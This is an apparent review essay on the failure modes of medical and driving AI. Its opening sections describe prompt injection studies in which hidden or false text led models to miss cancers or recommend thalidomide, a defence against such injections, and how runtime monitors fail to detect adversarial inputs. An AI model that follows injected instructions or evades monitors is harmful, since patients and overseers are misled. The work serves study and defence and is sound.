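A language model receives its instructions and the patient's data as one stream of input, and it may not distinguish between them. Prompt injection means adding text to the input to change the model's answer. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested it on four models that read both text and images. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers and added an instruction to describe the organ as healthy. The instruction was sometimes written in tiny or faint letters within the image. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without the instruction and 89% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, the figures were 17% and 57%.

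A second copy of the model, told to look for malicious content, didn't reliably catch the 594 attacks. Instructions to behave ethically cut the attacks' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't help the other three models. The attacks used only 18 images, so the evidence is weaker than the number of attacks suggests.

Similar attacks work on video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added false text to 100 clips of operations and endoscopies. When the text stayed on screen for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. In a separate test on bleeding, o4-mini-high did just as badly when the false text looked like ordinary device information. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes warned that the text didn't match the video,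 which is a crude form of attack detection. A surgeon might notice the text too, but not if the attacker added it between the camera and the model, because the surgeon's screen would look normal.

Patients who ask a chatbot for advice are even less likely to notice tampering. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated patients' conversations with three small commercial models. Hidden text led to unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without it. They then tested stronger models on one scenario, in which malicious software in a pregnant patient's browser added text to her message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Five successful attacks in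 five attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%, which would still be alarming.

Tests outside medicine usually find lower success rates. *INFUSE* (2026) tested AI agents on a range of tasks, and an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), success rates for five models ranged from 11% to 23%. The tasks and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, and Lee and colleagues chose attacks tailored to each medical scenario.

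The best evidence on detection comes from *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026), a study of systems in which several language models discuss a case before deciding. A single false passage in the patient's record changed up to 61% of correct answers to the attacker's choice. Discussion didn't reliably help, because every model had read the same passage. For one of these systems, the best existing defences stopped explicit instructions but often missed a false note that cited a team of specialists. That note worked in 31% or 44% of cases, depending on the underlying model, because it looked like something a doctor might write.

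Sakib and colleagues then asked the same models to check the false passage against the patient's symptoms and test results. The models rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases in which they had followed it. The team built a defence on this result:

1. One model separates the patient's findings from clinical judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. Another checks whether any of the judgements supports the system's decision. If none does, the decision stands.
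3. Otherwise, a third checks every judgement against the findings alone.
4. The system removes the judgements that fail and decides again.

On multiple-choice questions, this cut the attack's success rate to between 4% and 7% and barely changed accuracy on cases without an attack. The improvement was smaller on a test with written recommendations, where the share of harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%. Sakib and colleagues report that the defence stayed effective against attackers who knew about it or rewrote their text after seeing the system's answer. However, the defence relies on the medical findings being true. A forged blood result could pass as evidence, so a hospital would still need to check where its records came from.

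The hospital should also keep a copy of exactly what the model received. If software in a browser adds text on the way to the model, that text won't appear in the patient's record, and investigators who look only at the record will miss it.

### How much does the lack of known attacks prove?

None of this research documents a real patient harmed by deliberate tampering with medical AI. Sceptics can reasonably argue that criminals have easier options. Ransomware makes money without any knowledge of diagnostic models, and an insurance fraudster can submit another person's scan. When a radiologist also reads the image, invisible changes to the pixels fool only the model. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) concede that it can be hard to imagine how anyone would carry out such attacks in practice, but cite widespread medical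 fraud as a reason to prepare.

There are plausible motives for tampering, however. Levy and colleagues suggest that a patient might add a lesion to a brain scan to support an insurance claim, or make a fracture look slightly worse to get treatment sooner. A blackmailer could alter an unknown number of scans and demand money to reveal which ones. Signatures are especially weak against fraud, because a dishonest clinic may control both the scanner and its signing key. The insurer would then need other evidence, such as an independent scan.

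The lack of known cases is also stronger evidence against some attacks than others. A fake tumour added to a scan may be discovered when a biopsy or operation finds nothing there. A tumour erased from a scan looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and hospitals rarely have a reason to compare the archived file with the scanner's original. If half of all attacks were discovered, the lack of known cases would make more than about four attacks unlikely. If only one in 100 were discovered, there could have been nearly 300 attacks without any known cases.

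## Can a system recognise inputs it was not built for?

A monitor can recognise some unfamiliar inputs, particularly those that look very different from the training data. It is less reliable at identifying the inputs the model will get wrong, which usually matter more.

### How a monitor scores unfamiliarity

Many monitors reuse numbers that the model calculates anyway. A typical image classifier condenses the image into a list of internal numbers, called features, and then turns the features into a raw score for each possible answer. If there are K possible answers with raw scores z₁ to z_K, the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest monitor raises an alarm if the largest probability is low:

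*Maximum softmax probability = largest value of exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))*

The energy score uses only the bottom half of that fraction, as Hodge and colleagues note. It therefore keeps information about the overall size of the raw scores, which the division removes. A high energy suggests an unfamiliar input:

*Energy = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))*

Other monitors ignore the answers and measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images:

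*Distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)*

Here h is the image's features, μ is the average for one class of training images, and Σ describes how much the features vary within that class and how they vary together. This is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between the image and the class average. The monitor calculates this distance for every class and uses the smallest result.

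Suppose a model reduces each photograph of a skin lesion to two features. Benign training images average (1, 0) and malignant ones average (−1, 0). Within each class, the two features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The raw score for "benign" is twice the first feature, and the raw score for "malignant" is always 0. Someone photographs a malignant lesion next to a ruler. No training image contained a ruler, and its presence shifts the features to (3, 6).

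| | Ordinary benign lesion | Malignant lesion beside a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (1, 1) | (3, 6) |
| Raw scores (benign, malignant) | 2, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Energy | −2.1 | −6.0 |
| Distance to the nearest class | 1.0 | 6.3 |

The model assigns a 99.8% probability that the malignant lesion is benign. The softmax and energy scores both rate the image with the ruler as more familiar than the ordinary one. These two scores depend only on how far an image lies from the border between benign and malignant, and the ruler moved the image a long way in the benign direction. The distance score does reveal the problem, but only because the model's second feature happens to respond to rulers.

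*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the scores used to detect unfamiliar inputs all measure low confidence or unusual features rather than unfamiliarity itself. The best way to measure an input's distance from the training data also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which developers don't know in advance.

Real models can be confidently wrong too. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify instruments in gallbladder operations. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled an instrument in familiar images a "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to images of robotic instruments in operations on pigs.

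### Unusual, wrong or harmful

A monitor could be designed to detect unusual inputs, detect wrong answers from the model, or predict harmful outcomes. These often occur separately. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unusual, but the robot should work normally beneath it. A scan from the usual scanner may look ordinary, yet the model may miss a faint tumour in it. A wrong answer may do no harm if a radiologist corrects it.

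*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should judge monitors on whether they discard wrong answers. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by separating three kinds of monitor. The first checks whether the system is within its operating conditions, the second whether the input resembles the training data, and the third whether the model can handle the input. The 2026 paper treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough guide to errors. Predicting harm would also require knowing what the rest of the system will do with the answer.

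*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) measured how well monitors recognise unusual images and wrong answers. The researchers trained models on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested 16 monitoring methods on 478 images that had rulers or annotations. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for three of the methods on one type of network.

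| Monitor | Skin: unusual image | Skin: wrong answer | Breast: unusual image | Breast: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Energy | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

On the breast images, the distance monitor recognised annotations fairly well but was barely better than guessing at recognising wrong answers. On the skin images, the three monitors were about equally good at recognising wrong answers. The test included only about 55 breast images without annotations, so small differences mean little.

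Anthony and Kamnitsas also covered each ruler or annotation with a patch from elsewhere in the same image to see whether the model's answer changed. Some answers were correct only when the mark was visible. The softmax monitor discarded many wrong answers, but these accidentally correct ones made up a larger share of the unusual images it kept. A test of whether the model is wrong counts them as successes, although they could become errors if doctors started using rulers differently.

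*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites other studies in which methods designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs predicted errors relatively poorly. One response is to train a monitor on the model's own mistakes. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) starts with ordinary errors, then adds distorted images and deliberate attacks. Training the monitor to detect errors is the right goal, but it may still miss mistakes unlike those it was trained on.

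### Do rankings from everyday photographs carry over to medicine?

OpenMIBOOD compares 24 methods that developers can add to a finished model without retraining it. Its three benchmarks use 14 datasets and cover cells on tissue slides, instruments in gallbladder surgery, and brain MRI scans for Alzheimer's disease. Some test images differ only slightly from the training data, for example because of surgical smoke or a different scanner. Others show a different part of the body.

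Gutbrod and colleagues ranked the methods on cases between these extremes, such as other cancers, other instruments and brains with strokes or tumours. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for five methods. The last column shows the average share of unfamiliar images that each method missed when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | Cells | Instruments | Brain scans | Unfamiliar images missed |
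|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, many layers (MDSEns) | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 12% |
| Features and raw scores (ViM) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 49% |
| Distance, one layer (MDS) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 51% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 92% |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 92% |

The top result, from MDSEns, is less impressive than it looks. MDSEns combines distances from many layers of the network, including early ones that respond to simple colours and edges. It recognised images of a different cancer almost perfectly when they also came from another species, scanner and institution, but did much worse when only the type of cancer had changed. It may therefore mostly recognise differences in scanners and staining methods. It also used examples of unfamiliar images to weight the layers, and a hospital can't supply examples of kinds of image it hasn't yet encountered.

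Methods that use probabilities or raw scores tended to do better on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, while those that use features did better on medical images. ViM came closest to working on both, with an average area of 0.81 on the medical benchmarks and 0.72 on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images may suit feature-based methods because they vary less, but they leave the cause open. Because the rankings differ between image types, a hospital needs to test a monitor on the kind of images it uses.

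The benchmarks also contain a far higher proportion of unfamiliar images than a clinic would see. According to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, the average unfamiliar or shifted dataset was between 3 and 59 times the size of the familiar test set. At a clinic's lower rate of unfamiliar images, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

### Deliberate attacks

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs may not recognise an attack. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 monitors on images altered to fool the underlying model and judged all of them inadequate. Only two, both based on Mahalanobis distance, could detect some of the attacks. These are the areas under the ROC curve for four of the monitors on a standard ImageNet model:

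| Monitor | Many small changes (PGD) | One change (FGSM) | Smallest change that works (DeepFool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Energy | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The softmax and energy monitors scored images altered by PGD as more familiar than genuine ones, probably because PGD keeps pushing the image towards the wrong answer, which makes the model very confident. The Mahalanobis distance detected those images almost perfectly but was no better than chance against DeepFool, which stops altering the image as soon as the model's answer changes. None of these attacks was designed to evade the monitor, so an adaptive attacker would probably escape detection more often.

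### Unknown objects on the road

In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 drives with lidar and six cameras in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. In 33 of the drives, the car passed objects that did not belong to any class in the training data, such as cardboard boxes, ladders and shopping carts. The researchers placed some of these on or beside the road and came across others by chance.

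The best monitor, LIDO, uses the model's features and had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. But at a threshold that caught 95% of the lidar points on unknown objects, it flagged 33% of ordinary points. Ordinary points are far more common, so nearly all its alarms were false. When Yan and colleagues set the threshold using separate drives and then tested LIDO, the overlap between the points it flagged and the points on unknown objects was 1.07%. Unless LIDO missed nearly all the points on unknown objects, about 99 in 100 flagged points were false alarms.

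That measure is stricter than a car needs, because a car can avoid a ladder without recognising 95% of the points on it. Software that groups points and follows them over time might also remove many false alarms, but the test used single frames, so it can't show how much this would help.

The same score also worked very differently with different models. The maximum softmax probability had an area of 0.79 with one lidar model and 0.26 with another. Adding cameras also gave mixed results, raising one model's score for recognising known objects by 13.5 points on familiar drives but lowering it by 2.7 points on the test drives with unknown objects.

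Older camera tests give much better figures. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists a best false alarm rate of 2.1%, again at 95% sensitivity, on a set of 60 road photographs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one is calculated over pixels and the other over lidar points. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) reports that standard camera benchmarks exclude everything outside the road area, including buildings and sky. This hides false alarms that would occur in a car that processes the whole image.

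Bad weather makes unexpected objects harder to detect. *ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on computer-generated road scenes containing such objects. The average false alarm rate at 95% sensitivity rose from 7.8% in clear weather to 11.0% in bad weather. Real rain and snow also affect the sensors, so the difference could be larger on real roads.

### What a monitor can add to a safety case

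A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A monitor can support one part of this argument, the claim that the system will detect when it leaves the conditions its engineers planned for. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating the requirement as a number, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given sensitivity, rather than asking for a "robust" detector. Engineers can also use monitors to find gaps in the training data before release and to decide when to retrain the model afterwards.

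But a monitor's accuracy does not establish that the vehicle is safe. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing, and note that most studies, like those of attacks, test only the AI component. The model may still be wrong when the monitor raises no alarm. An alarm also does not show what to do next, since a blurred sign and a completely new one, for example, may need different responses.

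A monitor's speed also matters, but few of the reviewed papers report how long one takes to run. Even fewer report the longest time it might take, which designers of self-driving cars have to allow for. The simple scores are at least quick, adding no more than 0.25 milliseconds per frame in the DriveOSS tests.

### How many alarms can the fallback absorb?

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what an alarm triggers. If a car's monitor makes 10 decisions a second and each alarm stops the car, limiting needless stops to one every 100 hours would require a false alarm rate of 1 in 3.6 million decisions, assuming false alarms occur separately. If an alarm only makes the car slow slightly and look again, one false alarm an hour might be tolerable. That allows a rate of 1 in 36,000, so engineers can use a more sensitive threshold.

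On a flooded street, stopping is better than driving into deep water, but a stalled car blocks traffic. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) describes streets where the water was up to three feet deep. Engineers can't list every such situation in advance. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no programmed response for as the company expands to 15 US cities and more.

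Staff time usually limits how many flagged scans a clinic can review. Suppose a clinic reads 1,000 scans a week, of which 10 are unfamiliar, and sets its monitor to accept 95% of familiar scans. The monitor would needlessly refer about 50 familiar scans a week. At the average miss rates in OpenMIBOOD, MDSEns would catch about nine of the 10 unfamiliar scans, ViM about five, and the maximum softmax probability about one. If radiologists had time for only 20 extra scans a week, the clinic would have to make the monitor less sensitive and accept more misses.

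The trade-off between cases handled and errors made can be stated with two figures:

*Share of cases handled = cases the system answers / all cases*

*Error rate on handled cases = wrong answers the system gives / cases it answers*

Suppose a model would be wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans, and a monitor hands 200 of them to a radiologist:

| Monitor | Share handled | Errors handed over | Errors remaining | Error rate on handled cases |
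|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Recognises likely errors | 80% | 60 | 40 | 5% |
| Recognises unusual images | 80% | 10 | 90 | 11.25% |

Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the Mahalanobis monitor, which detects unusual images, could raise the error rate on the remaining images, because the model happened to do well on many of the images the monitor handed over. When they applied this monitor first and the softmax monitor second, the remaining answers were more accurate and depended less on the rulers and annotations, but the system handled fewer cases.

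Developers can plot the error rate at each threshold against the share of cases the system handles. The error rate alone would be misleading, since a system that handled only the easiest tenth of cases might make almost no errors.

To choose a threshold, a hospital could compare the expected harm from an answer with the harm from a referral. If a wrong answer is 50 times as harmful as a referral, the system should hand over any case with more than a 2% chance of error. For a self-driving vehicle, the harm from the fallback also depends on where the vehicle is, because stopping on a motorway is more dangerous than stopping on a quiet street.

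This rule needs a good estimate of the chance of error, which is hardest to get for unfamiliar inputs. For the malignant lesion beside the ruler, the model's own estimate of that chance is about 0.25%. The rule would accept that answer unless the hospital also checked how far the image was from the training data.

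## Do people catch what the system misses?

Radiologists who review a model's output and remote workers who respond to a car's requests for help catch some of the system's misses, but often fewer than they would if their errors were independent of the system's. Suppose a model and a clinician each miss 10% of cancers. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1 cancer in 100. If the clinician misses half of the cancers that the model misses, together they miss 5 in 100.

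The clinician can also dismiss a correct alarm, which adds to the total:

*Share of cancers the pair misses = m·q + (1 − m)·r*

Here m is the model's miss rate, q is the share of those missed cancers that the clinician also misses, and r is the share of correct alarms that the clinician dismisses. With m = 10%, q = 50% and r = 5%, the model and clinician together miss 9.5% of cancers, hardly better than the clinician alone.

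Clinicians and the model can miss the same cancers because some are hard for anyone to see, or because clinicians look less carefully when the model flags nothing. But images that are hard for the AI are often not hard for radiologists. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, the AI misread 14 of 148 X-rays that more than 90% of radiologists had read correctly, and four of those errors were misses. A radiologist should catch nearly all such errors if the AI's answer doesn't sway them.

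### A car that stopped and a person who answered "No"

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

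The car had stopped, as the law required, and the human check reversed that decision. In the formula above, r covers such cases, in which a person dismisses a correct alarm. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the driving software can reject an agent's advice. All seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned gave similar assurances, but his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on them. The incident shows that the safeguard can fail, but not how often.

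In the report, the senator also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection contributed. About half of Waymo's agents work abroad and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, which is unlikely to matter when the bus is stopped. The images, the wording of the question and the agent's attention seem more likely explanations. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA is separately reviewing Waymo's wider school bus recall, as Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports.

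### How to test a remote assistant

A tester could mix recorded scenes of school buses into the ordinary requests that agents receive and count the wrong answers of each kind. If the agents never wrongly answered "No" in 300 scenes with active signals, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 1%, at least for similar scenes.

The tester should also vary the wording. Waymo's prompt combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Asking separately about the lights and the stop arms would show which part the agent got wrong. The tester should check image quality too, because a flashing light can look switched off in a single frame.

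For a stationary car, the time an agent takes to understand the scene matters more than the network delay. Network delay matters more when the car is moving, because a car at 30 mph travels 3.4 metres in a quarter of a second. Companies reported average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds to the senator's office, and one reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla provided no figures.

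Workload is harder to assess from outside because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If every car were in service and sent one request an hour, and each answer took 30 seconds, an agent would be busy for about 21 minutes of the hour. At three requests an hour, the agents couldn't keep up. A test should include a surge in requests like the one during the San Francisco power cut.

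### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's answer despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. They saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

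*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. On some of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. The last two columns show how often readers rated those scans as clear.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, false AI mark |
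|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

More experienced readers were less affected by wrong suggestions in both studies, but even the most experienced readers in the mammography study chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Those figures probably overstate the harm. The study compared accuracy when the suggestion was wrong with accuracy when it was right, rather than with unaided reading, so part of the gap is the benefit of good advice. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Sánchez adds that the system was simulated, so the results can't be applied directly to a product in use.

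*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI product with ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without the AI and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They missed about 29% of these cancers without the AI, presumably because the cancers were hard to see, and roughly another 32% with it. This puts q, the share of the AI's misses that readers also miss, at 61%. At that rate, if a model missed 10% of cancers, the model and the reader would both miss about 6 in 100.

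False marks had the opposite effect. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they seem to have trusted the AI more when it marked nothing than when it marked something. The AI was wrong on nearly half the cases in the test, far more than in ordinary screening, which may have led them to doubt its marks. Eye tracking showed that their gaze settled slightly less often on the missed cancer cases, falling from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second, but that drop seems too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity.

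False AI results did mislead radiologists in a study of chest X-rays. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave radiologists made-up AI results for 90 X-rays. On eight X-rays without cancer that were falsely labeled abnormal, false alarms rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. On four with lung cancer that were falsely labeled normal, misses rose from 2.7% to as much as 33.0%. Misses increased by a similar amount in the mammography study, even though these lung cancers were easy to see and the cancers in that study were not.

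Bernstein and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the effect. When they told radiologists that the AI result would not be saved, the miss rate was 26.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas on the images it called abnormal, the miss rate was 20.7%. The boxes may have saved effort that radiologists could spend on other images. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement. Each miss rate also comes from only five radiologists reading four cancers.

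Bad advice can change a treatment decision even when the doctor reads the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, the trainees changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A test that recorded only their reading of the image would have counted those cases as successes.

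### Looking at something without noticing it

People also overlook conspicuous things when no AI is involved. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into one scan. The gorilla was about 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 83% of the radiologists missed it, a result that *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* also describes. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

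Radiologists have no reason to expect a gorilla, so 83% is not an estimate of how often they miss real diseases. But the experiment suggests that people can miss other findings when given a narrow task, as the language models did in Shin's tests. An AI mark might narrow a radiologist's attention in the same way, though the experiment didn't test this.

People also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe's estimate that about 0.4% of people in a North American screening population have the disease. If software removed half of the cases, all of them healthy, the rate among the rest would still be only 0.8%. The removed cases are a bigger worry, because if a radiologist reads them separately as a low-risk group, cancers will be extremely rare and the radiologist may miss a larger share of them. A remote agent who is mostly asked about parked buses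 could similarly get used to answering "No".

### Ignored alarms

Alarm fatigue sets in when people have seen so many false alarms that they begin to dismiss correct ones. Axelsson expected this to happen to security officers, and the frequent false alarms from Epic's sepsis model could have the same effect on doctors.

Clinicians in the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm usually dismissed warnings that came only from the AI. The trial used AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. Clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist and 57.2% of those flagged by both radiologists, according to DOTmed.

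Fatigue may not be the reason for these dismissals. If most AI-only flags were false alarms, dismissing most of them was right. To find out, researchers would need to know how many of the women whose flags were dismissed later had cancer. They would also need to check whether dismissals became more common during the trial, because fatigue should build up over time, while a sound judgement about the AI's accuracy could be stable from the start.

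False marks also take time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in the British eye-tracking study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Too few alarms can also be a problem, because a person with nothing to do for hours may stop watching, like the Uber safety operator in Tempe who was looking at her phone.

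### Do doctors lose their skill?

A fallback to a human works only if the human can still do the job unaided. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study covered only examinations done without AI. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

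Critics have offered other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

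The results with AI switched on also suggest that something else changed. The Hospitalist gives a detection rate of 25.3% for those examinations, lower than before the AI arrived, although AI normally raises the rate. The mix of men and women can't explain the drop, because the later group included more men, who have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating in a reply published with a letter about it from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

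A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of this table are comparable:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
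|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after they stopped using the AI as before they started. Their result is compatible with a change of between a 24% fall and a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp, while the Polish estimate was a 31% fall. A lasting loss that large therefore looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. A Japanese study that followed doctors for three years also found no decline, but *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that it covered one centre and its team included developers of the AI.

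The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once the AI is removed. If so, the doctors had developed a habit of relying on the AI rather than lost a skill. Patients would still be at risk on the day a cyberattack or fault shut the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

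### When people and AI do better together

In most studies, AI advice is right more often than wrong, so AI support often helps on average even if automation bias is real. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it, although a trial at Zhou's hospital found no benefit. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the Swedish MASAI trial also favoured AI-supported screening.

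Other studies counted how often people's answers improved or got worse after they saw AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images. After seeing the AI's answer, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so a wrong AI diagnosis can't explain the change. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists changed 128 of 500 diagnoses of brain scans with AI support, and 104 of the changes were correct.

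These comparisons show that doctors do better with AI than without it. Beating the AI alone is harder. In the randomised trial with written cases, GPT-4 alone did much better than the doctors who had access to it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

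The formula for the pair's misses helps explain this. The pair misses fewer cancers than the model alone only if:

*r < m·(1 − q) / (1 − m)*

Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers and the clinician catches half of those. For the two together to catch more cancers than the model alone, the clinician must dismiss fewer than about 5.6% of the model's correct alarms. If the model misses only 2%, the limit drops to about 1%. As the model improves, the clinician can dismiss fewer of its alarms without missing more cancers overall, unless the clinician can tell which of its answers are wrong. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which the clinician may still be useful for rejecting.

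Doctors can keep q low by forming their own opinion before they see the AI's answer. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* and calls it the cheapest available protection. This is sensible, especially for trainees, who follow wrong advice more readily. But it requires doctors to read every scan in full, so a hospital would lose much of the time that AI-supported screening saves.

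## How are failures found after release, and do the fixes hold?

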